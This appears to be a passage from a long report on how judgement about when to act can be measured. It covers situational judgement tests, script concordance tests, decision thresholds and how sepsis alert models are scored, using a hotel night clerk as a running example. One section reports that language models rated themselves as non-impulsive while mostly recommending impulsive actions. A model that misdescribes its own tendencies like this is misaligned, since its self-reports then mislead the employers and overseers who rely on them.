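The Remote Labor Index measures something close to the second part. If its 41.3% carried over to such a job, an AI agent that noticed every needed project would do 41.3% of them well. One that noticed half would do about 21% well, yet both would score the same on the index. In practice the second part might also change, because the projects that are easiest to notice may be easier or harder to complete. The index also doesn't penalize an AI agent that tends to start pointless projects, because a client wanted every project on it.

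Better models may well be better at noticing too. An engineer who knows how to fix a weak joint is more likely to notice one, and the same could be true of software. But the night clerk also needs to know that the couple came back early and how willing this manager is to be woken, and the clerk would not learn either fact by getting better at completing projects.

Defenders of these benchmarks could reply that assigned work is a large part of many jobs. A freelance designer usually starts when a client sends a brief, so the Remote Labor Index covers much of what she is paid for. Junior bankers and lawyers also spend much of their time on tasks that someone senior has assigned. A high score is directly relevant to this work, and an employer has no reason to discount the score just because the AI agent might be a poor night clerk.

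An employer can also divide a job so that a person notices what needs doing and an AI agent does it. The clerk could watch the desk and have the software rearrange breakfast for the coach party. This works as long as the employer keeps somebody in a position to notice. If the hotel moved the clerk to an office across town and sent him only the messages the software flagged as important, he would probably miss the text from room 308.

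Assigned work also contains smaller decisions about when to act. The user file in the APEX-SWE task might contain last year's customers. A good worker would probably ask before uploading it, but she would fail if the tests ran before she got an answer, because the tests check for an uploaded file.

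## Do tests of judgement measure judgement in context?

Employers who try to test for judgement usually use a situational judgement test, which describes a situation at work and asks which response is best or most likely. Psychologists revived the format in 1990 as a cheap alternative to watching candidates carry out realistic exercises. A hotel could use one to test fifty applicants for the night desk in an afternoon. But people can answer many of the questions correctly without seeing the situations.

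### How the tests work

Test developers often start by asking people who know the job for incidents that somebody handled well or badly. They turn each incident into a short description with several possible responses, and experts rate how effective each response would be. Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, describe several ways to turn those ratings into a score. In one simple method, test takers pick the best and worst responses. They gain a point for each pick that matches the experts' and lose a point for each pick that reverses it, such as choosing the experts' worst response as best.

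Here is an invented item for the night desk. At 3:00 a guest on the fourth floor complains about voices in the corridor. The voices belong to a wedding party whose taxi comes at 3:10. Which response is best, and which is worst?

| Response | Experts' average rating out of 10 | Points if chosen as best | Points if chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise, explain that the party leaves in ten minutes, and check later that the corridor is quiet | 8.7 | +1 | −1 |
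| Go upstairs and ask the party to wait in the lobby | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the guest that weddings are always noisy | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wake the duty manager | 1.8 | −1 | +1 |

Someone who saw only the four responses would probably still choose the first as best, because it is polite and includes a follow-up. It also reveals that the noisy guests are about to leave.

### Taking the situations away

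Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015), in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, ran two experiments with real tests. They randomly assigned people to answer either the full questions or a version that showed only the response options.

The first experiment used the Teamwork-KSA Test, a widely used commercial test with 35 questions on topics such as resolving conflicts and planning work. The participants were 257 students and 179 working adults. The second experiment used ten questions each from the teamwork test, a test of employees' integrity and a test of pilots' judgement. Its participants were 552 pilots with an average of sixteen years' experience.

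| | Teamwork test, 436 people | Three tests, 552 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 30 |
| Average score with the situations | 20.6 | 19.7 |
| Average score without them | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| Questions where the situation made no significant difference | 16 to 25 (46% to 71%) | 13 to 19 (43% to 63%) |

The last row gives ranges because the results depend on how strictly one allows for chance. Testing 35 questions separately will produce some differences by luck, and the higher figures come from correcting for this. The correction makes small real differences easier to miss, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the situation was useless.

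The average scores avoid this problem. Each question on the teamwork test has four responses and one right answer, so guessing would earn about 8.8 points. People who saw the situations scored 11.9 points above that, and people who didn't see them scored 8.9 points above it. About three-quarters of the advantage over guessing therefore remained without the situations.

Only four of the ten flying questions became clearly harder without their descriptions, the same number as for teamwork. The pilots' results are more surprising, because a decision about where to land would seem to depend on the weather and the state of the aircraft. By the looser standard, seven flying questions became harder, compared with five for teamwork. Flying may therefore depend on the situation a little more, but ten questions are too few to tell.

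To find out how people chose answers without knowing the situation, Krumm and colleagues asked 40 other people to think aloud while answering teamwork questions with the situations removed. Many relied on general rules, for example that involving the whole team is fair or that a response would motivate people. They were right 60% of the time when they used such a rule and 36% of the time when they didn't. Comparing the answer options helped much less.

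### General knowledge or a reading of the situation?

Lievens and Motowidlo conclude that the tests mainly capture general knowledge of what works. People learn from their parents and at school that being helpful usually gets better results than being rude, and they bring this knowledge to jobs they have never done. On this view, the wedding question measures whether an applicant knows that courtesy works. Lievens and Motowidlo recommend designing tests to measure such knowledge deliberately and spending less effort on detailed situations.

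Critics replied that deleting the description still leaves clues to the situation in the responses. In the full version of one of the pilots' questions, an alternator fails on a night flight and the battery will last between 15 and 30 minutes. All four responses begin with declaring an emergency, three involve turning off most of the electrical equipment, and one involves heading for an airport "clearly visible" seven nautical miles away. A pilot who reads only the responses can work out most of what has gone wrong.

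In *Is it all in the eye of the beholder?*, Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues (2020) found some support for the critics in three studies with 1,239 people. For most questions, how people perceived the situation helped predict their answers, even when they saw only the response options. So candidates seem to imagine a situation and respond to it. But the night clerk has to respond to the text from room 308 without a list of answers to work backwards from, which is a very different task.

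A test can also include questions about the situation itself. Lievens and Motowidlo describe a video test by Rockstuhl and colleagues in which people had to say what the characters in each scene were thinking and feeling, as well as how best to respond. Their answers about the scene helped predict performance in international work beyond what their chosen responses predicted. Ordinary tests leave out these questions, so they miss information about how well people judge situations. A version for the hotel might show the messages from one night and ask what is going on in room 308 before listing any possible responses.

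Later work found that a question depends more on its situation when the description includes cues that call for a particular trait. In the wedding question, such a cue might be that the guest sounds frightened, which calls for sympathy more than information. In *Situation descriptions in situational judgment tests*, Schäpers, Krumm and colleagues (2026) added or removed such cues in two main studies, with 269 and 1,092 people. The cues affected how many questions people answered correctly, but made little difference to how the scores related to other measures of the same qualities. A question can therefore depend more on its situation without the test as a whole measuring something new.

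The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded much of this work through two grants. The DFG's final report, *Taking the Situation in Situational Judgment Tests Seriously*, describes responses to the tests as "not very 'situational'" and probably driven mostly by the response options. The last study in the programme found that people's perceptions of the situation predicted their answers poorly, which weakens the 2020 result. The evidence now favours the general-knowledge interpretation for most ordinary written tests, except for questions carefully written to depend on a detail.

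### The tests still predict performance

A test that predicts job performance does not necessarily measure how people read situations. For judgement tests, Lievens and Motowidlo report average correlations with performance of 0.34 from a 2001 meta-analysis and 0.26 from one in 2007. A 2022 reassessment of hiring methods by Paul Sackett and colleagues also gives 0.26, but it relies on the 2007 data. It gives 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions.

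A correlation of 0.26 means that a situational judgement test accounts for about 7% of the differences in performance (0.26 squared). Once an employer knows a candidate's mental ability and personality scores, the test accounts for only another 1% or 2%. That can still be worth having when a hotel chooses among fifty applicants, because the test is cheap.

Removing the situations barely changes these correlations, according to DFG. The two findings are compatible, because knowing that courtesy works is useful in most jobs. The manager could reasonably use a high score to predict that an applicant will be pleasant to guests, but she would need other evidence that the applicant would have telephoned room 308. She could check any test of her own by seeing how well people do without the descriptions of the situations.

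### Scoring against experts who disagree

Many decisions have no agreed best response. For example, doctors may disagree about whether a new symptom justifies another test, and an answer key with only one correct choice would hide that disagreement. Medical schools therefore use script concordance tests, which give partial credit for answers that only some experts chose. The "scripts" are the organised knowledge of typical cases that experienced doctors are thought to rely on.

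Each question describes a case and a possible diagnosis or action, then adds one piece of information. The candidate says how the new information changes things, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning*, which used such a test with a panel of ten eye specialists, gives the usual scoring rule:

credit = panel members who chose that answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

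Suppose a clerk is thinking of calling room 308 because of the text about the pharmacy. He then learns that the husband was leaning on his wife's arm when they came back from dinner. Does this make the call more or less appropriate? Ten experienced clerks might answer like this.

| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less appropriate) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (less appropriate) | 0 | 0 |
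| 0 (no difference) | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1 (more appropriate) | 3 | 0.50 |
| +2 (much more appropriate) | 6 | 1 |

The script concordance format suits judgement about when to act better than an ordinary quiz, because it can test whether candidates recognise when a new fact should change a decision and when it should not. But the test writer still picks out the fact for them, as in other tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the task as interpreting data, which is only one step in a doctor's reasoning.

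The score also measures agreement with the panel, which may be wrong. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of thirteen geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect pooled opinion and not an external standard. If five clerks answered −1 and five answered +1, both answers would earn full credit, although at least one group must be mistaken. A candidate who answered 0 would get no credit. A typical expert also scores below 100%. The ten clerks in the table's example would average 0.77 against their own key.

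Scores can depend as much on how people use the scale as on what they think. Matthew Lineberry and colleagues showed in 2013 that, on one test, someone who answered 0 to every question, meaning that the new information never mattered, would outscore most of the people who took the test seriously. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, found that on three other tests this strategy scored higher than random guessing but below the average of the real candidates. Test writers can limit the problem by including few questions where 0 is the most popular answer, but those are the questions that test restraint.

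Experts who agree about a case may also disagree about the difference between +1 and +2. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cites Lineberry's advice to use a three-point scale instead of a five-point one. In *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) point out that rival scoring methods reflect different views of what the test measures. The choice of scale is one example, since only the five-point scale treats the strength of an opinion as part of the skill.

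ShadowBox exercises also compare people with an expert panel, but they use the disagreement for training. Gary Klein developed them from an idea by Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer. The trainee works through an incident, which can come from a critical decision interview, and stops at several decision points. At each one she ranks possible actions, priorities or pieces of information and writes down her reasons. Then she sees how the experts ranked them and why.

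The reasons can reveal more than the ranking. A trainee clerk might put telephoning room 308 first, as the experts do, because she thinks the guest will complain if nobody replies. Her ranking would earn full marks, but her explanation would show that she had missed the possible illness. Written reasons also let the trainer see whether an expert who disagreed with the panel had noticed something the others overlooked. Studies of the method have mostly measured whether trainees' rankings move closer to the experts', so they offer little evidence about how the trainees later behave at work.

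### How AI systems do on these tests

By 2024, some chatbots were outscoring people on a situational judgement test. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, by Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, compared five chatbots with 276 people applying to train as pilots. The test had twelve difficult social situations, and its answer key had never been public. Each chatbot took it ten times. Scores could range from −24 to +24. The applicants averaged 14.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, and the weakest chatbot, Gemini, averaged 13.9, about level with the applicants.

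These applicants were a strong comparison group, since pilot applicants tend to do better on such tests than the general population. But the result is much less surprising if the tests mostly measure general knowledge about how to treat people, because a language model can learn a lot of that from text. In one of the twelve situations, none of the chatbots picked the experts' best response in any of their fifty runs, while 59% of the applicants did.

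*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google, let models answer in their own words. The researchers wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better action. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice and used another language model to decide which action each answer recommended.

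The strongest models nearly always agreed with the people when all ten chose the same action. When only eight of the ten agreed, even these models recommended the opposite in roughly 15% to 20% of cases. Some mistakes were about when to act. A user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked her savings or her work schedule. All ten people would have told her to wait, but Grok 4 told her to book. In another scenario, a colleague was spreading lies about the user's work. Most people favoured confronting the colleague immediately, but Gemini 3 Flash recommended letting it go.

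Where people were evenly divided, each model still gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average when asked repeatedly, and ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an experiment that used six language models instead of experts as the panel for a script concordance test. Such a panel is cheap, but the high agreement among models suggests it may agree on questions that would divide doctors, and an AI agent could score well simply by resembling the models that marked it.

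Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one action, so the models could not ask the user a question first, as a good clerk would often want to. The choice most people made is a social norm and may not be the one that would have turned out best.

### Saying, advising and doing

The same study compared models' self-reports with their recommendations. Every model rated its own tendency to recommend impulsive behaviour in the lower half of the scale. Yet in scenarios where people had no strong preference, most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. An employer who asks an AI agent whether it thinks before acting will therefore learn little from the answer.

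A model's advice may not match what it does. A model that tells a user to wait before sending an email might send it when it controls the account, and a model that gives rash advice might be more careful with its own tools, or constrained by them. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite work by Hua Shen and colleagues that also found gaps between models' stated values and the actions they chose, but choosing an action from a description is different from carrying it out. To compare advice with action, the hotel could first ask a model what it would do about the text from room 308. Later, it could put the same text among the messages in a simulated night shift, with a working telephone and no question attached. A difference between the two results would show how much the question had helped.

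### AI systems and uncertain medical cases

Script concordance tests have been harder for AI models than most medical exams. McCoy and colleagues compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 junior doctors and 300 senior physicians on 750 questions from ten sets. In an early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the best of four models scored 63.6%. The version published in 2025 tested ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models often matched or beat the students but did not reach the senior physicians' level.

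Most relevant here, the models chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise when new information should not change their judgement. Models trained to reason at length before answering were especially prone to these mistakes. At the hotel, a model making them would treat every further detail as a reason to call or not to call, even though many details are irrelevant.

Part of the gap may come from the five-point scale. A model that answers +2 where most of the panel answered +1 loses credit even though it agrees about the direction. Scoring the same answers on a three-point scale would show how much of the gap comes from exaggeration and how much from getting the direction wrong, which would worry a hospital more.

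Developers have also replaced the models in that study. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes the study's questions in a suite of 30 medical tests used to compare 61 models, but its overall rankings combine the results with those of other tests. A model with a weak script concordance score can still reason well on other tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 58.2% on McCoy's questions, but *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a study in which the same model did better than physicians on some clinical reasoning tasks.

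Language models seem to have a more general difficulty with incomplete information. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 language models were better at diagnosing from full information than at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

Models also agree with experts less often when the experts disagree with each other, which doesn't necessarily mean the models have worse judgement than the experts. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation* compared three models with a large panel of breast cancer specialists. On 25 questions where at least 80% of the panel agreed, the models matched the panel's choice 84% to 88% of the time. On the other 114 questions, they matched it 54% to 59% of the time. But a specialist picked at random from the panel would also match the panel's choice less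 than 80% of the time on those questions, so the models may have been no worse than another specialist. To find out, the researchers would have to score each panel member against the rest in the same way.

### Judging people by watching them work

Employers mostly judge skill by watching people work, and they usually record that judgement as a supervisor's rating. A rating has an advantage over a written test because the supervisor can see whether the worker notices a problem that nobody has pointed out. Ratings also affect how the tests are judged, because researchers who study hiring usually use ratings as the measure of job performance.

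Researchers disagree about how reliable supervisors' ratings are. In 1996 Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt estimated that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.52 on average. A 2024 meta-analysis by You Zhou and colleagues put the figure at 0.65. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in 2000 that such correlations do not measure reliability, because two supervisors may see a worker in different circumstances or want different things from the job, and so can disagree without either being wrong.

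The dispute affects the figures for hiring tests, because researchers adjust a test's correlation upwards to allow for unreliable ratings:

adjusted correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)

If a test correlates at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings, adjusting for unreliability in the ratings raises the correlation to 0.28 if their reliability is 0.52, or to 0.25 if it is 0.65. If Murphy and DeShon are right, neither adjustment is justified.

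Adjusting a supervisor's ratings cannot add information about work the supervisor did not see. The hotel manager is asleep for most of the night clerk's shift and knows mainly about the times he woke her. She may rate him highly because he never wakes her. Two managers could agree perfectly on his rating even though both slept through most of his work.

Supervisors of junior doctors have to decide how much to let a trainee do alone. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005 that training should be organised around these decisions, known as entrustment decisions. For each activity, such as admitting a patient at night, the supervisor chooses a level of independence. The trainee may start by only watching, then act with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor on call, and eventually work alone and supervise others. Supervisors bear the consequences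 of these decisions, whereas in an ordinary rating they only judge whether the trainee is "above average".

Tara Kennedy and colleagues studied how supervisors decide whether a trainee can work independently in *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008). They observed 88 members of hospital teaching teams at work and later held 36 long interviews using filmed examples. Supervisors considered the trainee's truthfulness, conscientiousness and awareness of her own limits as well as her knowledge and skill. A trainee who knows less but calls for help at the right moment may be safer to leave alone than a more skilful one who never calls. The study did not test whether the trainees whom supervisors trusted made fewer mistakes.

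Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors relied on a trainee's language, such as how she presented a case, to judge whether to trust her. This may work reasonably well for people, who usually learn to describe patients clearly by looking after many of them. Language is a poor guide to an AI agent, which can write a fluent handover about a guest it has misunderstood. The hotel manager would learn more by comparing the nights when the agent asked for help with the nights when it made mistakes. An agent that recognises its limits should ask mostly about the cases it would otherwise have got wrong.

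## How should the timing of an action be scored?

To compare those nights, the manager has to decide which of the agent's choices were mistakes, and she can't judge that from the outcome alone. A call to room 308 may have been right even if the husband only had indigestion, because nobody at the desk could have known that at 2:20. A fair score depends on how likely trouble seemed at the time and how much harm each kind of error does.

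### How sure does the clerk have to be?

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs m, while hits and correct restraint cost nothing. If p is the probability that a message needs action, the expected costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × 1

cost of not acting = p × m

Acting is cheaper when 1 − p is less than p × m, which means when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the clerk should act only when trouble is more likely than not. If a miss is three times as bad, he should act when the chance of trouble is above 25%, and if it is 20 times as bad, above about 5%. In that last case, a clerk who sees a one in ten chance that the husband in 308 is seriously ill should call. Nine in ten such calls will be unnecessary, and a manager who treats each unnecessary call as a mistake will teach him to stop calling.

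The manager can choose m by asking how many needless calls she would accept to prevent one miss. Her answer will differ between a sick guest and a late coach, so each kind of message should have its own m.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this reasoning to office software in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to be about a meeting. He gave each of the four outcomes its own value. Acting and not acting are then equally good at this probability:

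threshold = loss from acting needlessly ÷ (loss from acting needlessly + loss from failing to act)

With losses of 1 and m, this is the clerk's rule. Horvitz stressed that the threshold depends on the circumstances. It should be higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help is then worse, and lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if help didn't appear.

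LookOut could also ask the user whether she wanted help, which adds a second threshold. Suppose m is 20 and the clerk can text room 308 to ask if everything is all right. Texting incurs a loss of 0.2 if nothing is wrong and 2 if the husband is ill, because it delays help by a few minutes. The clerk should then do nothing if the probability of illness is below about 1%, ask if it is between 1% and 29%, and send help without asking if it is above 29%. If he couldn't ask, he would send help above 5%.

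### What waiting costs and what it can teach

The clerk can often wait before deciding. Acting now then has to be better than the best result he can expect from deciding later.

In another paper from 1999, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel worked out what a delay costs. People usually find out later even if nobody alerts them, so an alert is worth only the harm that the earlier news prevents. In a simple case:

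net value of an alert = harm per hour of delay × hours saved − cost of the interruption

Suppose the manager gets up at 6:30. An email from the laundry arrives at 4:30, and each hour it goes unread does 0.1 units of harm. Waking her would prevent 0.2 units of harm but cause 1 unit, so the clerk should let her sleep.

This formula includes what the clerk loses by waiting but not what he may learn. Suppose the boiler alert and the text from room 308 each have a 10% chance of being serious, and m is 20 for both.

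| | Boiler alert | Text from room 308 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting now | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What the clerk will learn in ten minutes | Whether the pressure recovers | Probably nothing |
| Cost of a ten-minute delay if the trouble is real | 1 | 10 |
| Expected cost of waiting, then deciding | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The clerk should wait on the boiler but call room 308 at once, although both messages are above the 5% threshold. Waiting on the boiler does harm only in the one case in ten where the trouble is real, and by then he knows that he has to act. If he waited on room 308, he would have to make the same decision ten minutes later, with a possible heart attack under way.

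Computer scientists study this problem as early classification, in which a program has to identify a stream of measurements before the stream ends. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) states the rule for waiting: decide now only if no later moment promises a lower expected cost. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, recommend a score that follows from it:

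score = average over all cases of (cost of the error, if any + cost of the delay)

Under this score, a clerk who wakes the manager at 5:30 about the coach has made the right decision but is still penalized for the missing breakfasts. Such scores usually assume that delay can only increase the penalty. That assumption does not hold for the coach email, because the clerk can also wake her too early.

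It is less clear how much a program gains by estimating what it will learn later. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) found in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* that looking ahead explained much of their methods' success. Renault and colleagues compared nine published methods with three very simple ones, such as deciding as soon as confidence passes a fixed level. The simple methods often did surprisingly well.

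Looking ahead can also go wrong, because a clerk who always expects the next ten minutes to settle the matter will never call anyone. One safeguard is what Horvitz called bounded deferral, described in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017). The software holds an alert while the person is busy, but delivers it after a maximum delay that she has chosen, even if she is still busy.

### Two clerks

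In this invented comparison, two clerks each face the same 1,000 decision points, of which 50 need action.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Misses | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Correct restraint | 855 | 931 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Total cost if m is 20 | 295 | 519 | 1,000 |
| Total cost if m is 3 | 125 | 94 | 150 |

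Clerk A has lower accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, than a clerk who never acts. This is because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad (m = 1). Clerk A is much better than clerk B if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but clerk B is better if it is only three times as bad. The two clerks do equally well when 95 + 10m = 19 + 25m, or when m is about 5.

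Clerk A may be no better than clerk B at recognising trouble. He acts on 80% of the messages that need it and 10% of those that don't, while clerk B acts on 50% and 2%. Two people of about equal skill could produce these figures if one wanted to be surer before acting. Then the manager could bring clerk B's figures close to clerk A's by telling him to call sooner. To find out whether the clerks are equally skilled, she could have both rate their concern about every message and calculate the AUC, which measures how well the ratings separate the two kinds of message, whatever cut-off each clerk uses for acting.

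But she can't tell from AUC where to put the cut-off, or whether she could accept the number of calls. If the desk gets twenty messages a night, 1,000 decision points take fifty nights. Over that time, clerk A would act 135 times, or nearly three times a night, and clerk B would act less than once a night. A manager who can accept only one call a night can't use clerk A as he is, however large m is.

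Hospitals have the same problem with scores that predict which patients will get worse. *Partial VOROS* (2025) reanalysed three widely used scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in Connecticut. An earlier study of the same data had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two. The reanalysis found that the three scores' curves of hits against false alarms cross one another, so the choice between them depends on how serious a missed case is relative to a false alarm and on how many patients staff have time to check. Even so, *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) notes that warning systems often use cut-offs that ignore staff capacity, and that AUC remains the main measure of the algorithms behind them.

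### One sepsis alert, three scores

AUC can also be misleading about timing, because the evaluator has to choose which of an agent's many judgements to count. Epic, which makes the patient-record software used by many American hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model gives the patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen cut-off can trigger an alert. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version.

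*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The model ran without showing staff its scores. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of the stays.

The AUC was 0.86, which is very good, when the researchers judged each stay by the model's highest score. It was 0.62 when they judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires, to spare staff repeated alerts. When the researchers added an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

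The first figure depends on hindsight scoring, which uses a case's outcome to choose which decision to count. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score from the whole stay. A nurse could not use this method at the bedside because she would have to know in advance when the sepsis would start.

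Suppose the clerk wakes the manager about a hotel guest five nights in a row, and the guest falls ill on the fifth. Hindsight scoring counts only the last few hours before the illness, so it records one hit and leaves out the four earlier false alarms. In the same way, the method discards any false alert that came more than eight hours before a patient's sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

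The difference matters to the staff who receive the alerts. At a cut-off of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5% by stay and about 4% by prediction. The number of false alerts for each true one is:

false alerts per true alert = (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value

That gives about 6 when counted by stay and 24 when counted by prediction. The formula is a rearrangement of the action rule, so on average an alert that is right 4% of the time is worth a response only if a miss is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Catching one case of sepsis may well justify 24 unnecessary brief looks at patients, but 24 unnecessary courses of antibiotics would be much harder to defend. The calculation assumes that the alert prevents the miss, which it can't do if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

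### Does counting every prediction solve the problem?

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found a smaller gap for the same version across 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four American health systems. The last three columns of the table are based on every prediction and whether sepsis followed within twelve hours.

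| Health system | AUC by stay | AUC by prediction | Flags that were correct | Flags to check per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 3% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.81 | 4% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.85 | 5% | 21 |

All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients. The Tufts study used the standard version, which Tuttle and colleagues expect would improve with local data. The Tufts researchers also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so the model got no credit for its higher scores soon after admission, when sepsis was most common. This method may explain some of the difference.

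But the share of correct flags was about as low in these four systems as at Tufts, because sepsis follows so few predictions that even a model that ranks patients well will mostly raise false alarms. Emory's figures imply that sepsis followed within twelve hours of roughly six predictions in every thousand. The model flagged 42% of those six, or two or three, and 5% of the other 994, or about fifty.

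Counting every prediction also has faults. Tuttle and colleagues checked each patient hourly, so someone whose score stayed high for six hours could count as six false alerts, although a nurse might see it as one continuing worry. The result when each alert mutes later ones may also be too harsh. The researchers think early false alerts silenced useful later ones, and this probably did happen. But if a true alert fires at one o'clock and the patient develops sepsis at six, the silence in between shouldn't count as a failure to warn, because staff already know.

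Tuttle and colleagues say that neither method fully solves the problem and that the choice depends on how the hospital uses the model. In an example from Wong and colleagues, staff need to check only four to eight flags for each case if a flag just puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If the flag calls a doctor to the bedside, the twelve-hour figures apply.

### Scoring the first alarm

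One way to avoid hindsight is to fix the cut-off before the test and then record when the first alarm comes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using software that monitors language models while they write. They studied loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. An alarm has to come before the loop begins to leave time to step in, because a later one can only confirm that something has gone wrong.

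The usual method is to judge each response by the monitor's highest score. A rule that only flags responses that reach the length limit then gets an almost perfect AUC, although it can never warn in advance. In another check, keeping only the highest score from each response, which usually came deep inside the loop, removed nearly every early warning but left the AUC unchanged.

They therefore set each monitor's cut-off on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm. Then they measured how often the first alarm came before the loop and compared this with the rate for random alarms, because a loop that starts late leaves plenty of time for an alarm to come first by chance. The best monitors warned before most loops in two of the three language models, but in the third, most first alarms came too late.

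This method needs a known starting point. Software can usually find the word where a loop begins, but an illness may have no clear first moment. Test data can also contain information from the future before anyone scores the test. Renault and colleagues cite a finding that 71% of the standard datasets in their field had been rescaled using the average of each complete series, which a program working in real time could not know until the series had ended.

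### When the answer key contains the doctors' suspicion

The sepsis studies have a second problem, even if the scoring avoids hindsight. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, blood cultures and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in severe infection. If the model's inputs include these orders, its predictions may be based partly on a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model, which used antibiotics as an input, on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the official definition of sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they included only predictions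 made before the patient met the definition, and 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after the first such order. They raise the possibility that the model was "looking over the shoulders of clinicians".

This was probably only part of the reason. The researchers also built a simple model that used no data on orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the same cut. Any model has less data early in a stay. Judging each stay by its highest score may also have added to the fall. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after admission, whereas the others typically stayed for 86 hours. Cutting off the later data could leave the septic patients with only a few scores, while many of the others kept several days' worth and had more chances to reach a high one. Here, hindsight scoring could have made the model look worse than it was.

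The second version seems to depend less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues discarded everything after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC by stay fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. Under the definition used to train the model, removing everything after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference, but removing everything after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

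Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well before doctors recognise sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The two may still be compatible, because a separate measure of how many flags were correct rose at the same time. This would happen if the cut had left mainly sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart.

The orders also affect the reference standard. Under Sepsis-3, a common research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. Live alerts can prompt those orders and so help make their own predictions count as correct. The alerts were on during Wong and colleagues' study. Recorded sepsis was no more common than before, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham studies avoided this risk by hiding the scores from staff.

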